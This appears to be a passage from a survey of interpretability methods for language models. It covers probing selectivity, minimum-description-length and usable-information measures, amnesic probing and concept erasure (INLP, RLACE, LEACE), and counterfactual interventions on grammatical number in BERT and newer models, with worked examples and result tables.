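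*Probing via Prompting* (2022) revealed another weakness in the control when it tested a method that gets its answers by prompting the language model. The method scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, 19.80 points below its score on the real ones, which made it look like the least selective probe in the study. Other tests in the same study suggested the opposite. Each word is assigned its tag at random, but activations carry information about which word is present, and a probe can use that information to predict the tag. A small gap may therefore partly reflect how well a model preserves the identity of words. The usual reasoning attributes any success on random tags to the probe because it assumes that activations can't carry information about them.

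Researchers still use this method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, presents selectivity as the standard baseline and treats a high value as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property. That is too strong, because high selectivity rules out only the shortcut that the control was designed to expose. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control for a different shortcut. Its probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. On two models from 2024, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, all 50 probes beat this control,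 by averages of 0.284 and 0.263 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That is good evidence against the positional shortcut. But these probes did not test for grammar, so we can't infer from them that Hewitt and Liang's figures for ELMo would hold for newer models.

### Counting the cost of the probe

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a measure that includes the effort needed to extract labels from activations. Suppose Alice and Bob both have a set of activations, but only Alice has the labels. The measure is the number of bits she must send for Bob to recover every label. If they already shared a trained probe, this number would be the probe's total loss, because a well-predicted label takes few bits to send. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the measure must also count the bits needed to convey it.

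They calculate this in two ways. In one, Alice sends the probe's weights, using fewer bits for weights that needn't be precise, and then the labels. In the other, she sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block, which covers 0.1 per cent of the data, without using a probe. Alice and Bob then each train the same probe on that block, use it to compress the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. If the activations make the property easy to learn, the probe soon predicts the labels well and the later blocks take few bits.

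Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment using a neural network probe with two hidden layers. The code lengths in the table come from the first method and are in thousands of bits. Sending the real tags without a probe would take about 5,100 thousand bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
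| Word layer (no context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

At the word layer, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, because a word's random tag is the same in every context, while its real tag can change. Encoding the random tags still takes a much longer code, because a bigger probe is needed to learn them. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings at this layer. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Changing the random seed for training also changed whether ELMo's first or second layer had the higher accuracy, but not which had the shorter code.

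This measure avoids the data-processing argument, because two sets of activations can carry the same information and still need very different probes. But a short code may not be due to what the model learned. In a separate experiment on part of speech, the code took 483 thousand bits with the word layer alone, 273 thousand with randomly weighted layers added, and 209 thousand with ELMo's trained first layer. Most of the improvement therefore came from mixing in neighbouring words, which required no training.

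### Information for a limited decoder

Someone who intercepts an encrypted message has all the information in the original but can't use it without the key. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to what an observer is able to compute. We first choose a class V of allowed decoders, such as all linear probes. The usable information is then

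I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

where H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average loss that any decoder in V can achieve with X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can achieve without it. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. For any smaller class it may be less, and computation can increase it.

Grammatical agreement is a simple example. Suppose one layer records the number of the subject and the number of the verb separately, each as +1 for plural and −1 for singular, and that all four combinations are equally common. The subject and verb agree when the product of the two values is +1, but no weighted sum of the values separates the agreeing pairs from the others. The best linear probe can only give agreement a probability of one half in every case, so the usable information about agreement is zero, even though the mutual information is 1 bit. If the next layer multiplies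 the two values together, a linear probe can predict agreement from the product, and the usable information rises to 1 bit while the mutual information stays the same.

Xu and colleagues say that their measure violates the data-processing inequality. The inequality is a theorem about mutual information, so this does not disprove it. *Data Checklist* (2024) says more carefully that processing makes existing information more usable but creates no new information.

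In experiments, Xu and colleagues found the measure more effective than mutual information for inferring which variables depend on which and for building fair representations. *Conditional probing* (2021) applies the measure to grammar. It compares a probe that receives a baseline, such as the word's fixed embedding, together with the activation against one that receives the baseline and a row of zeros. The difference shows how much the activation adds to the baseline for that class of probe. When the baseline is the word's embedding, this excludes what the probe could learn from the word alone.

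*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also sets out a version of usable information for single cases, which bears on the problem with "waltzes". Harding looks only at the probe's confidence, whereas this pointwise measure compares the probability the probe gives the correct label with and without the activation. Suppose the correct label for "waltzes" is "noun", and the probe gives it a probability of 0.2 with the activation and 0.5 without. The activation then carries log₂(0.2/0.5), or −1.32 bits, of pointwise usable information. The negative value means that the probe would have done better by ignoring the activation. With this measure, Harding's test of use could distinguish removing good information from removing bad information.

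### Information that the task does not need

Information that is easy to extract from a model may still be of no use to the model. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander and colleagues (2020) studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found that the models encoded linguistic properties the task didn't require.

Something similar happens outside language. *Use and usability* cites an image network trained only to classify objects in pictures. Linear probes could still recover an object's pose from the network's middle layers, though not from its input or output layers. This is not very surprising, since training need not remove all irrelevant information, especially if removing it takes extra computation. Later work on BERT found that how accurately a probe recovers a property doesn't predict how much the model uses that property.

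### What a probing result takes for granted

Davies and Khakzar describe a strong form of the assumption behind probing, on which a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict it. On this view, correlation is enough for representation, as in the information-only account of the frog. *Use and usability* places this view at the first and least demanding of three levels, where a state represents whatever it carries information about. At this level, your heart rate represents how excited you are. At the second level, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or in a format the system could use, and at the third, the state must actually affect what the system does. The levels suit different purposes, and *Use and usability* doesn't rank the third above the first. A researcher comparing how networks compress their inputs may need only the first.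 Someone explaining why a model chose the wrong verb needs more, because correlation alone doesn't allow for misrepresentation.

The experimenter's labels also supply the content, as they do in Harding's tests. *Use and usability* gives the example of cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. The cells carry information about an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a bit of texture. Nothing at the first level favours one of these descriptions over the others. Hewitt and Liang found a grammatical version of this problem in their probes' mistakes. The neural network probe often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, although the correct tag was singular. They suspected that it was combining signs of plurality, such as the final "-s", with signs that the word was a name. The linear probe made this mistake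 much less often. Calling the result "information about part of speech" doesn't show whether the activations track the official tag or only such cues, and a control with random tags wouldn't show it either.

The last assumption is about the decoder. Restricting probes to linear ones tests whether the information is in a usable format, so *Use and usability* counts linear decoding as a second-level method. The usual argument for linear probes is that they can do less computation of their own. Davies and Khakzar give an extreme example of a powerful probe. Some captioning systems connect a fixed image model to a language model and train the language model to describe pictures. The language model could be called a probe, but nobody would credit the image model with everything in the captions. However, a linear probe may miss information that later layers can extract, because neural networks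 are highly non-linear and their middle layers don't have to make anything linearly separable.

Restricting the decoder allows for error, which the first level does not. If a system can only separate nouns from verbs with a straight boundary, some nouns may fall on the wrong side, and we can say that the system misrepresents them. But in a probing experiment, the probe sets the boundary. Unless the model's later layers set it in the same place, a noun on the wrong side shows only that the probe misclassified it.

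## Amnesic probing of BERT as a test of use

If BERT relies on part of speech to predict words, its predictions should get worse when that information is removed from its activations. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), published three years before Harding's criteria, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used this idea to test whether BERT uses six grammatical properties that probes can find in it.

### Projecting out what a probe finds

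To delete information they used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had designed mainly to reduce gender bias. It starts with a linear probe, which gives an activation h the score w·h + b. We scale the weights w to length one, call the result u, and replace every activation with

h′ = h − (u·h)u

This removes the part of the activation along the probe's direction. Since w·h′ is zero for every input, the probe's score is always b, and the probe gives every activation the same label. But several directions may carry information about the property, so a new probe trained on the edited activations may still predict it. If it does, we project out its direction too, and repeat until a new probe is no more accurate than always guessing the most common label (the majority rate). Elazar and colleagues stopped once a probe's accuracy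 was within one percentage point of this rate. With more than two labels, each round removes one direction per label.

Suppose an activation has only two values. Two plural subjects give (1, 0) and (1, 4), and two singular ones give (−1, 0) and (−1, −4). The widest gap between the groups runs along the first value, so the first probe's weights are (1, 0), and projecting out that direction sets the first value to zero. The plurals are now at (0, 0) and (0, 4), and the singulars are at (0, 0) and (0, −4). A second probe can still classify three of the four correctly from the second value, while guessing would get two right on average. We therefore project out that direction too, which turns all four activations into (0, 0) and removes all the information in them, not only grammatical number.

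### Six properties removed from BERT

Elazar and colleagues edited activations from the last layer of BERT-base, after which the model only scores each word in the vocabulary. The task was to predict the word at each position. In the first experiment BERT could see the word, so it was right about 94 per cent of the time. The properties were coarse part of speech (12 tags), fine part of speech (45 tags), the word's grammatical relation to the word it depends on (41 dependency labels), the type of named entity, and whether a phrase starts or ends at the word.

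| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) | After restoring the label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.00 | 7.05 | 12.31 | 73.78 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.50 | 12.31 | 56.47 | 92.68 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.34 | 61.92 | 89.65 | 97.26 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.53 | 83.14 | 92.56 | 96.06 |
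| Phrase start | 36 | 85.12 | 94.21 | 93.75 | 96.96 |
| Phrase end | 22 | 83.09 | 94.32 | 93.86 | 96.93 |

Removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94.12 to 61.92 per cent, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.65. Probes detected phrase starts 85 per cent of the time, but removing that information raised accuracy slightly, from 94.00 to 94.21 per cent, so BERT's final step evidently didn't need it. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used the information, a possibility that editing the last layer can't test.

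Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from removal. The absolute rank correlation was about 0.09. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the phrase boundaries alone show that a property can be easy to find and unimportant to the final step. The six properties rank in exactly the same order by damage as by number of directions removed, so Elazar and colleagues decline to say which property matters most.

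A second experiment hid each word behind a placeholder, as in BERT's training, and accuracy before any edit was about 57 per cent. Removing coarse part-of-speech information reduced accuracy much more for some kinds of word than for others. Accuracy fell from 82.29 to 16.64 per cent on determiners such as "the" and from 78.01 to 4.28 on conjunctions, but only from 42.91 to 34.26 on nouns. In some sentences BERT's prediction changed from "and" to "rotate" or from "of" to "say". Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted 200 nouns and verbs before the edit and 3,982 after it. This is better evidence than the overall drop in accuracy because it fits Harding's later demand that the output get worse in an expected way. A model without part-of-speech information should put words of the wrong kind in the gap.

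### Random directions and restored labels

The random control is needed because almost any large edit will do some harm. If removing random directions does as much damage as removing the ones the probes found, the experiment gives no evidence that the model uses the property. Coarse part of speech passes this test easily. But for dependency labels, removing random directions cut accuracy to 12.31 per cent, so only about five points of the 87-point fall from removing the probes' directions are specific to those directions.

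The control fails completely for this property on hidden words, since accuracy was 4.67 per cent after either edit. INLP required 820 directions, more than the 768 values in an activation. Removing that many at random leaves nothing of the activation, so BERT makes the same prediction at every position.

The other control tests whether the edit removed only the intended property. Elazar and colleagues gave each label its own list of 32 numbers, attached the correct list to each edited activation, and retrained the final step. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the label is enough to explain the damage. With coarse part of speech restored, accuracy reached 97.26 per cent, above the original 94.12. But attaching labels to unedited activations and retraining also adds three to four points, so the fair baseline is somewhat higher than the original. With dependency labels restored, accuracy recovered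 only to 73.78 per cent on visible words and 20.46 per cent on hidden ones, so that edit must have destroyed other information too.

Full recovery is imperfect evidence that the edit removed only the target property. Knowing that a word is a determiner leaves few candidates, so the retrained step could do well even if the edit had also removed unrelated information, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge. Harding notes that INLP is not guaranteed to preserve other properties. If the probe for another property relies on overlapping directions, the projection will change that probe's output too. She also thinks INLP is stronger than her test requires, because it removes all the information about the property that linear probes could use, when reducing it would be enough.

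### Removing less

In the two-value example, INLP erased everything, although a smaller edit would have been enough. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) present RLACE, a method for finding the projection that removes a fixed number of directions and makes the best linear probe trained on the result perform as badly as possible. They prove that when the probe is a linear regression predicting one number, removing a single direction is enough, and that INLP generally starts with a different direction. In the example, that single direction is (1, 2), while INLP began with (1, 0).

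The direction (1, 2) is also the line between the average plural activation, (1, 2), and the average singular one, (−1, −2). Mean projection, which Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, propose, projects out the difference between class averages directly. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that this is the right target. No linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. The reason is that a linear score averaged over a class equals the score of the class's average, so if the averages coincide, the probe's scores are on average the same for every class. Their method, also called LEACE, makes the averages equal with the smallest possible edit:

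r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation, W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the directions in which the classes differ after rescaling, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Applied to the example, the methods give:

| Activation | After INLP | After mean projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.8, −0.4) | (0, −2) |
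| Plural (1, 4) | (0, 0) | (−0.8, 0.4) | (0, 2) |
| Singular (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (−0.8, 0.4) | (0, 2) |
| Singular (−1, −4) | (0, 0) | (0.8, −0.4) | (0, −2) |
| Average squared change | 9 | 8.2 | 5 |

After either of the newer edits, each plural has the same position as a singular, so no probe can recover number. But the activations still have two different positions, and a later layer could use that difference for something other than number.

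Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the six BERT experiments with these methods. The data for the other three were not available. Each cell below gives word accuracy on visible words, first after targeted removal and then after removing the same number of random directions. Accuracy before any edit was 94.12 per cent.

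| Method | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, Elazar and colleagues | 7.05 / 12.31 | 12.31 / 56.47 | 61.92 / 89.65 |
| INLP, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues | 8.74 / 4.67 | 14.60 / 4.86 | 72.95 / 90.21 |
| Mean projection | 79.49 / 93.98 | 65.39 / 93.85 | 86.87 / 94.05 |
| LEACE | 86.82 / 93.71 | 70.96 / 94.01 | 90.18 / 93.95 |

With INLP, the original result for fine part of speech did not replicate. The method needed to remove 765 directions, up from 585, and removing that many at random lowered accuracy more than removing the targeted ones. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference to random factors in training the probes. Mean projection and LEACE removed only 41, 45 and 12 directions for the three properties, and removing that many at random barely lowered accuracy. With these methods, all three properties pass the control.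 Even dependency labels on hidden words pass, since LEACE lowers accuracy from 56.98 to 48.20 per cent and random removal lowers it only to 56.54.

The repeat experiment supports the claim that BERT uses part of speech, but suggests that the first experiment greatly exaggerated how much. With LEACE, the drop for coarse part of speech shrinks from 32 points to 4. Mean projection, which can also prevent every linear probe from detecting part of speech, gives a drop of 7 points, so 4 can't be taken as the true figure. The size of the effect depends on the removal method as well as on BERT, and these figures come from single runs on one model.

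The removal method also affects where in BERT part of speech seems to matter. Belrose and colleagues removed coarse part-of-speech information from one layer at a time. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, where it removed 360 dimensions from the activations. LEACE removed only 17, had little effect before layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11. Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest effect for visible words at layer 11, after subtracting the effect of random removal, so layer 11 looks more credible than layer 6.

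### Properties that go together

A smaller edit can still remove the wrong property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe may rely on a correlated property even when the intended one would allow perfect accuracy. Suppose an activation has two values, the first recording the subject's number and the second recording tense. Two plural subjects give (1, 1) and (3, −1), and two singular ones give (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The first value alone separates plural from singular. But the closest plural and singular points, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), also differ in tense, so a probe trained to maximize the gap between the two classes gives both values equal weight. Projecting out the probe's direction turns both of these points into (0, 0). A later layer that reads only tense can no longer tell them apart, so its output gets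 worse, and we wrongly conclude that the layer was using number.

Kumar and colleagues show that this happens in practice. They trained classifiers on examples that all had the same value of some concept, so the classifiers had no reason to use the concept and removing it should have made no difference. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "no" and "never". But whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the removal, INLP eventually reduced the classifier to guessing.

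The random control helps little here, because a random direction among hundreds is unlikely to line up with the correlated property. Restoring the label works better, since a label for negation shouldn't bring back lost evidence about contradiction. But a closer correlation between the two properties both worsens the problem and weakens this control, because the label for one then makes up for more of the loss of the other.

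Kumar and colleagues conjecture that any method based on probes will fail in similar ways. LEACE doesn't need a trained probe, but it removes the whole difference between the class averages, whatever produced it. If plural subjects occur more often with the past tense, erasing number will also remove some information about tense. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a variant, SPLINCE, that preserves the covariance between the activations and the labels of the main task. Preserving it makes sense when the aim is a fair classifier. In a test of use, it could hide the effect being tested, because a property that helps with the task will usually be correlated with the right answer.

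### Traces that linear probes miss

All these methods assume that whatever reads the activation reads it linearly. When Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to remove gender from a set of word vectors, a linear probe's accuracy fell from 100 to 49.3 per cent, but a small neural network still recovered gender 85.0 per cent of the time. The assumption is most plausible when only BERT's final scoring step follows the edit, and much less plausible for an edit to layer 3, because any of the nine non-linear layers after it could use the information that remains.

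In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel and colleagues note that, after erasure, gender might be impossible to recover from a set of biographies as a whole but still be recoverable among the nurses' biographies. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that LEACE's guarantee also covers the whole dataset and not each group within it. Even after an edit has removed grammatical number on average, a model that first distinguishes questions from statements could still use number within each type.

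Researchers have also tried to remove non-linear traces. *Shielded Representations* (2023) uses neural networks as the probes that guide the removal, and *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) applies LEACE and then makes the class distributions match. Belrose and colleagues doubt that any method could stop every possible decoder without damaging the activations, unless we know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the information could be encrypted, and even finding it would be infeasible.

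### Use without a difference

Under amnesic probing, a property counts as used only if removing it changes the output. This idea faces a standard problem from the philosophy of causation. Suppose two people throw stones at a bottle, and the first stone breaks it a moment before the second would have. The first throw caused the breakage, even though the bottle would have broken without it. A language model may have similar backup mechanisms. If one layer supplies the subject's number and another can supply it when the first fails, removing it from the first layer may not change the output, even though the unedited model was using it there.

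Elazar and colleagues found that later layers can rebuild what an edit removes. After they removed coarse part of speech from any one of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words unmasked, probes on later layers did only about 6 to 13 points worse than usual. The later layers may have drawn on non-linear traces of the property, so this doesn't prove that BERT has a backup. Either way, an unchanged output after an early edit is poor evidence that BERT didn't use the property.

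Belrose and colleagues respond by removing the property at every layer. Their procedure, concept scrubbing, applies LEACE to the first layer, computes the next layer from the edited activations, applies LEACE there, and repeats this through the last layer. They say that using INLP this way would turn a model's output into gibberish. On LLaMA 7B, a model from Meta that predicts the next word, scrubbing part of speech raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random removal left it at 0.69. This is strong evidence that the model uses part of speech somewhere. Scrubbing every layer also disables backups that rely on linear information, but it doesn't show which layer matters.

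On Pythia 12B, another model of the same kind, the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20. A predictor that ignores context and uses only the frequency of each word piece would score 2.66. It's hard to see why losing part-of-speech information would make a model worse than that. More likely, the edits produced activations that never occurred in training, and the later layers processed them poorly.

### What "no part of speech" looks like

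A removal intervention needs a state that represents the absence of the information. It isn't obvious that BERT has one for part of speech, since every word in its training text had some part of speech. INLP sets the removed component to zero, whereas LEACE sets it to its average over the data, which can be far from zero. An older method that resembles LEACE, but doesn't restore the average or adjust for correlations within the activations, raised LLaMA 7B's loss to 3.24 bits per byte, compared with 1.73 for LEACE.

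For grammatical number, the average lies somewhere between singular and plural, and later layers might treat it as unclear. The average of nouns, verbs, conjunctions and nine other categories is harder to interpret. If BERT lacked information about the missing word's part of speech, we might expect it to predict common words, many of which are determiners, prepositions and conjunctions. Instead it sometimes replaced "and" with "rotate". INLP may therefore have left some activations resembling those of verbs, which would make the edit closer to a counterfactual intervention than to a removal. The drop in accuracy would still show that BERT's final step responds to the directions that INLP removed. But it would measure the effect of encoding the wrong part of speech, which could reduce accuracy more than encoding none.

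## Changing grammatical number inside a model as a test of use

Removing grammatical number from an activation, like removing part of speech, may produce an activation unlike any that the later layers received in training. A counterfactual intervention avoids this by replacing one value with another. We edit the activation to encode a plural subject instead of a singular one, then check whether the model now gives a plural verb a higher probability than a singular one.

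Changing grammatical number is a stricter test than removing it because we can use the content we attribute to the activation to predict a particular output. In Harding's example, removing number changes the probabilities of "is" and "are" from 99 and 1 per cent to 50 per cent each, but the same might happen if the edit had simply damaged the activation. If we instead change the number from singular to plural, the probability of "are" should rise to near 99 per cent, and it's hard to see how damage alone would cause that.

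### Moving an activation across a probe's boundary

Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, present a method called AlterRep. It starts with the same series of linear probes as iterative nullspace projection (INLP), each with a direction at right angles to the others. INLP sets the activation's component along each direction to zero, whereas AlterRep keeps the component and controls its sign. If the directions wᵢ have length one, and h_N is what remains of h without those components, the two edited versions are

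h⁺ = h_N + α Σ |wᵢ·h| wᵢ

h⁻ = h_N − α Σ |wᵢ·h| wᵢ

where α sets the strength of the edit. Take the activation (3, 2) and a single direction, (1, 0). With α at 1, h⁻ is the mirror image (−3, 2). With α at 4, the value in the main experiment, it is (−12, 2). The second value stays the same because the probe doesn't depend on it. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that every probe in the series gives the intended answer after the edit, but the proof doesn't cover any other probe, or BERT's later layers.

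Their experiment edited a different property and used grammatical number to measure the effect. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb is outside the relative clause "the officers love", so it must agree with "skater". If BERT encoded the verb as inside the clause, "are" should become more likely, because the verb would tend to agree with "officers".

To find the directions, they trained probes on pairs such as "My cousin that liked the book hated movies", where "book" is in a relative clause, and "My cousin liked the book and hated movies", where it isn't. All the verbs were in the past tense, which made it unlikely that the directions would also carry information about number. They then edited the placeholder's activation at one layer at a time and measured the wrong verb's share of the total probability BERT gave to "is" and "are".

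Encoding the verb as inside the clause raised this error from about 8 per cent by up to 14 percentage points, with the largest rise at layer 7 of 12. Encoding it as outside lowered the error by at most 2 points, which was within the margin of error. BERT already preferred the right verb in 95 per cent of these sentences, which left little room to improve, and the drop was larger on the sentences it had got wrong. Edits along random directions did not produce this pattern. Probes could detect clause membership with over 90 per cent accuracy at every layer above the word embeddings, but only edits to the middle layers had the predicted effect.

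This is good evidence because the same edit should have different effects in different sentences. Encoding the verb as inside the clause should favour "are" after "The skater that the officers love" and "is" after "The officers that love the skater". It should make no difference when both nouns are plural, and Ravfogel and colleagues found no significant change in such sentences. An edit that just pushed BERT towards plural verbs could not produce this pattern. The effect is modest, though. Even at layer 7, the right verb kept roughly 78 per cent of the probability. Either the edit only partly changed how BERT encoded the clause, or BERT has other ways of finding the subject.

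### Following a probe's gradient

AlterRep can only change what linear probes detect. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, use a method that also works with non-linear probes. It is the small-step procedure to which Harding proposes adding a penalty for side effects. Each step lowers the probe's loss for the chosen answer:

h ← h − η × (gradient of the probe's loss with respect to h)

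The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step.

They tested this on ambiguous sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". The verb should be "were" if she saw both of them, and "was" if "the dog" starts a new clause. Their probes read sentence structure from the activations of BERT-large, which has 24 layers. Distance probes predict how many steps separate two words in the sentence's grammatical tree, and depth probes predict how far each word is from the top. With a three-layer distance probe, editing the activations towards the plural reading made plural verbs more likely than editing them towards the singular reading did, at layers 4 to 21. Depth probes were also accurate, but editing with them had no consistent effect. No probe had a consistent effect on a version of BERT further trained to answer questions.

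The method resembles an adversarial attack, in which tiny, carefully chosen changes to a picture make a classifier give it an absurd label. Tucker and colleagues reply that they only move the model between two legitimate readings of a sentence, and that an edit which changes the probe's output but not the model's is informative because it shows that the probe and the model rely on different information. This is a fair answer to the charge that they are just forcing errors, but it doesn't show that the edited activation resembles one that BERT would produce by itself.

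Their negative results also turned out to depend on the probes. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, suspected that BERT duplicates grammatical information, as in Harding's example of number encoded twice, and that the earlier edits had missed the copy that later layers use. They estimated how much information BERT's fourth-layer activations carry about a word's depth in the syntax tree. The estimates were 2.2 nats for the first half of each activation (a nat is about 1.44 bits), 2.6 for the second half and 2.7 for the whole, so most of the information in either half is also in the other.

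Their remedy is to hide a random selection of the activation's values from the probe at each training step, so that it can't depend on a single copy of the information. With 40 per cent of the values hidden, edits guided by depth probes considerably shifted BERT's choice of verb, where before they had almost no effect. Edits guided by the new probes also had effects in some models with extra training where the older probes had produced none. But a probe that draws on every trace of a property also guides an edit that changes more of the activation, and some of those traces may partly encode other properties. The larger effect could come from reaching the copy that BERT uses or from this wider disturbance.

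### Where BERT uses number

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, distinguish functional encodings, which a model relies on, from spurious ones, which only a probe relies on. To tell them apart, they chose the task of picking the verb form that agrees with the subject, which no model can solve without using number. BERT does this well, so it must use number somehow. To find out where and in what form, they removed number information with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Because they removed the information rather than switching its value, their results don't show that changing singular to plural inside the model would make it pick the plural verb.

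"Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number" (Lasri et al., 2022) found that BERT relies on a linear encoding of number, with separate sets of directions for nouns and verbs. A probe trained on nouns and verbs together was almost perfect, so its accuracy did not reveal this separation. The paper also found that information about number passes from the subject to the verb's position between layers 3 and 8, mostly through other words in the sentence.

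This affects where a counterfactual intervention can work. Editing the subject's activation after layer 8 should be too late, because the verb's position already has the information. Editing it at layer 5 may only partly work, because some of the information has already moved to the positions of other words. In either case, the verb might stay singular even though BERT used the subject's number earlier.

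### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

All these experiments depend on edits that change the intended property and nothing else. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured how well six methods do this in BERT. Each method was meant to change the encoded number of the subject in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", while preserving the number of the noun just before the verb, here "keys".

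They judged each edit with validation probes, which played no part in making it. They split more than a million Wikipedia sentences into 40 per cent for training the probes that guided the edits, 40 per cent for training the validation probes, and the rest for testing. In the validation probes' training data, they made the grammatical number of the two nouns statistically independent, so that one noun's number would not help a probe predict the other's.

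Completeness measures how close the validation probe's output is to the one the edit was meant to produce. For a counterfactual intervention on a property with two values, it is simply the probability the probe gives to the new value. Selectivity measures how little the probe for the other property has moved:

selectivity = 1 − (change in the probe's output) / (largest change possible)

Suppose we change the subject from singular to plural, and the validation probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9. Completeness is 0.9. Suppose also that the probe for the nearby noun gave "plural" 0.8 before the edit and gives it 0.6 afterwards. It has moved by 0.2, and the furthest it could have moved was 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 0.75. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores:

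2 × 0.9 × 0.75 / (0.9 + 0.75) = 0.82

The harmonic mean is low whenever either score is low. An intervention that changes nothing has perfect selectivity and, if the probe was confident, completeness near zero. The ordinary average of those two scores is about 0.5, but their harmonic mean is close to zero.

The table shows each method's scores on BERT's last layer, at the strength that made the method most reliable. RLACE is the removal method that searches for the most damaging projection of a fixed size. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, which come from research on adversarial attacks, follow a probe's gradient.

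| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | counterfactual, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | counterfactual, gradient | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | counterfactual, gradient | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | counterfactual, gradient | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

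No method was reliable at every layer. The gradient methods scored highest at layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep at layers 10 to 12, while the removal methods scored lowest at nearly every layer. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode number less linearly in its early and middle layers. If so, Harding's provisional rule that proxies should be linear is safest near the output and riskier at the middle layers, where experimenters most often intervene.

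AlterRep and INLP used the same probes here, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.46 must come from how each method uses them. Canby and colleagues think the problem is removal itself. We can change "boy" to "boys", but no English sentence has a subject with no number, so the validation probes were never trained on activations like the ones removal produces. Removal counts as complete only if the probe gives singular and plural a probability of one half each, but after INLP it still gave one of them about 83 per cent on average.

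The standard is somewhat harsh, because about 70 per cent of the subjects in the test were singular and a probe that relied only on that base rate would score just 0.6. But 0.33 is well below 0.6, so the standard can't fully explain the low score. Part of the reason may be that INLP leaves non-linear traces. The validation probes in the table were small neural networks, and INLP looked more complete when Canby and colleagues used linear probes.

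Before any edit, BERT chose the correct verb form 98.62 per cent of the time. AlterRep reduced this to nearly zero at most strengths. If the edit had only erased the subject's number, BERT would still have been right about half the time, so it must have been responding to the new value. The gradient methods could reduce accuracy as much, but only at strengths beyond their most reliable setting, where they disturbed the other noun more. A large effect on the output is therefore poor evidence that an edit changed only the subject's number.

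Selectivity also covers only one other property, so an edit could score perfectly and still disrupt tense. About 83 per cent of the sentences don't have that property, because no other noun comes just before the verb.

### Editing along the model's own output

Canby and colleagues tested only BERT, which was six years old by then. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, applied the same scores to two models that predict the next word: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters, and Pythia-70M, which has 70 million. They also introduced a method called HDMI that needs no probe to make the edit. The experimenter names the verb the model prefers and the one it should prefer instead, such as "is" and "are". HDMI then moves the activation in whichever direction most increases

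score("are") − score("is")

where the scores are the numbers the model turns into probabilities. At the last layer, this direction is just the difference between the two lists of weights that the model uses to score the two words.

Each cell below gives completeness, selectivity and reliability for subject–verb agreement in the Wikipedia sentences.

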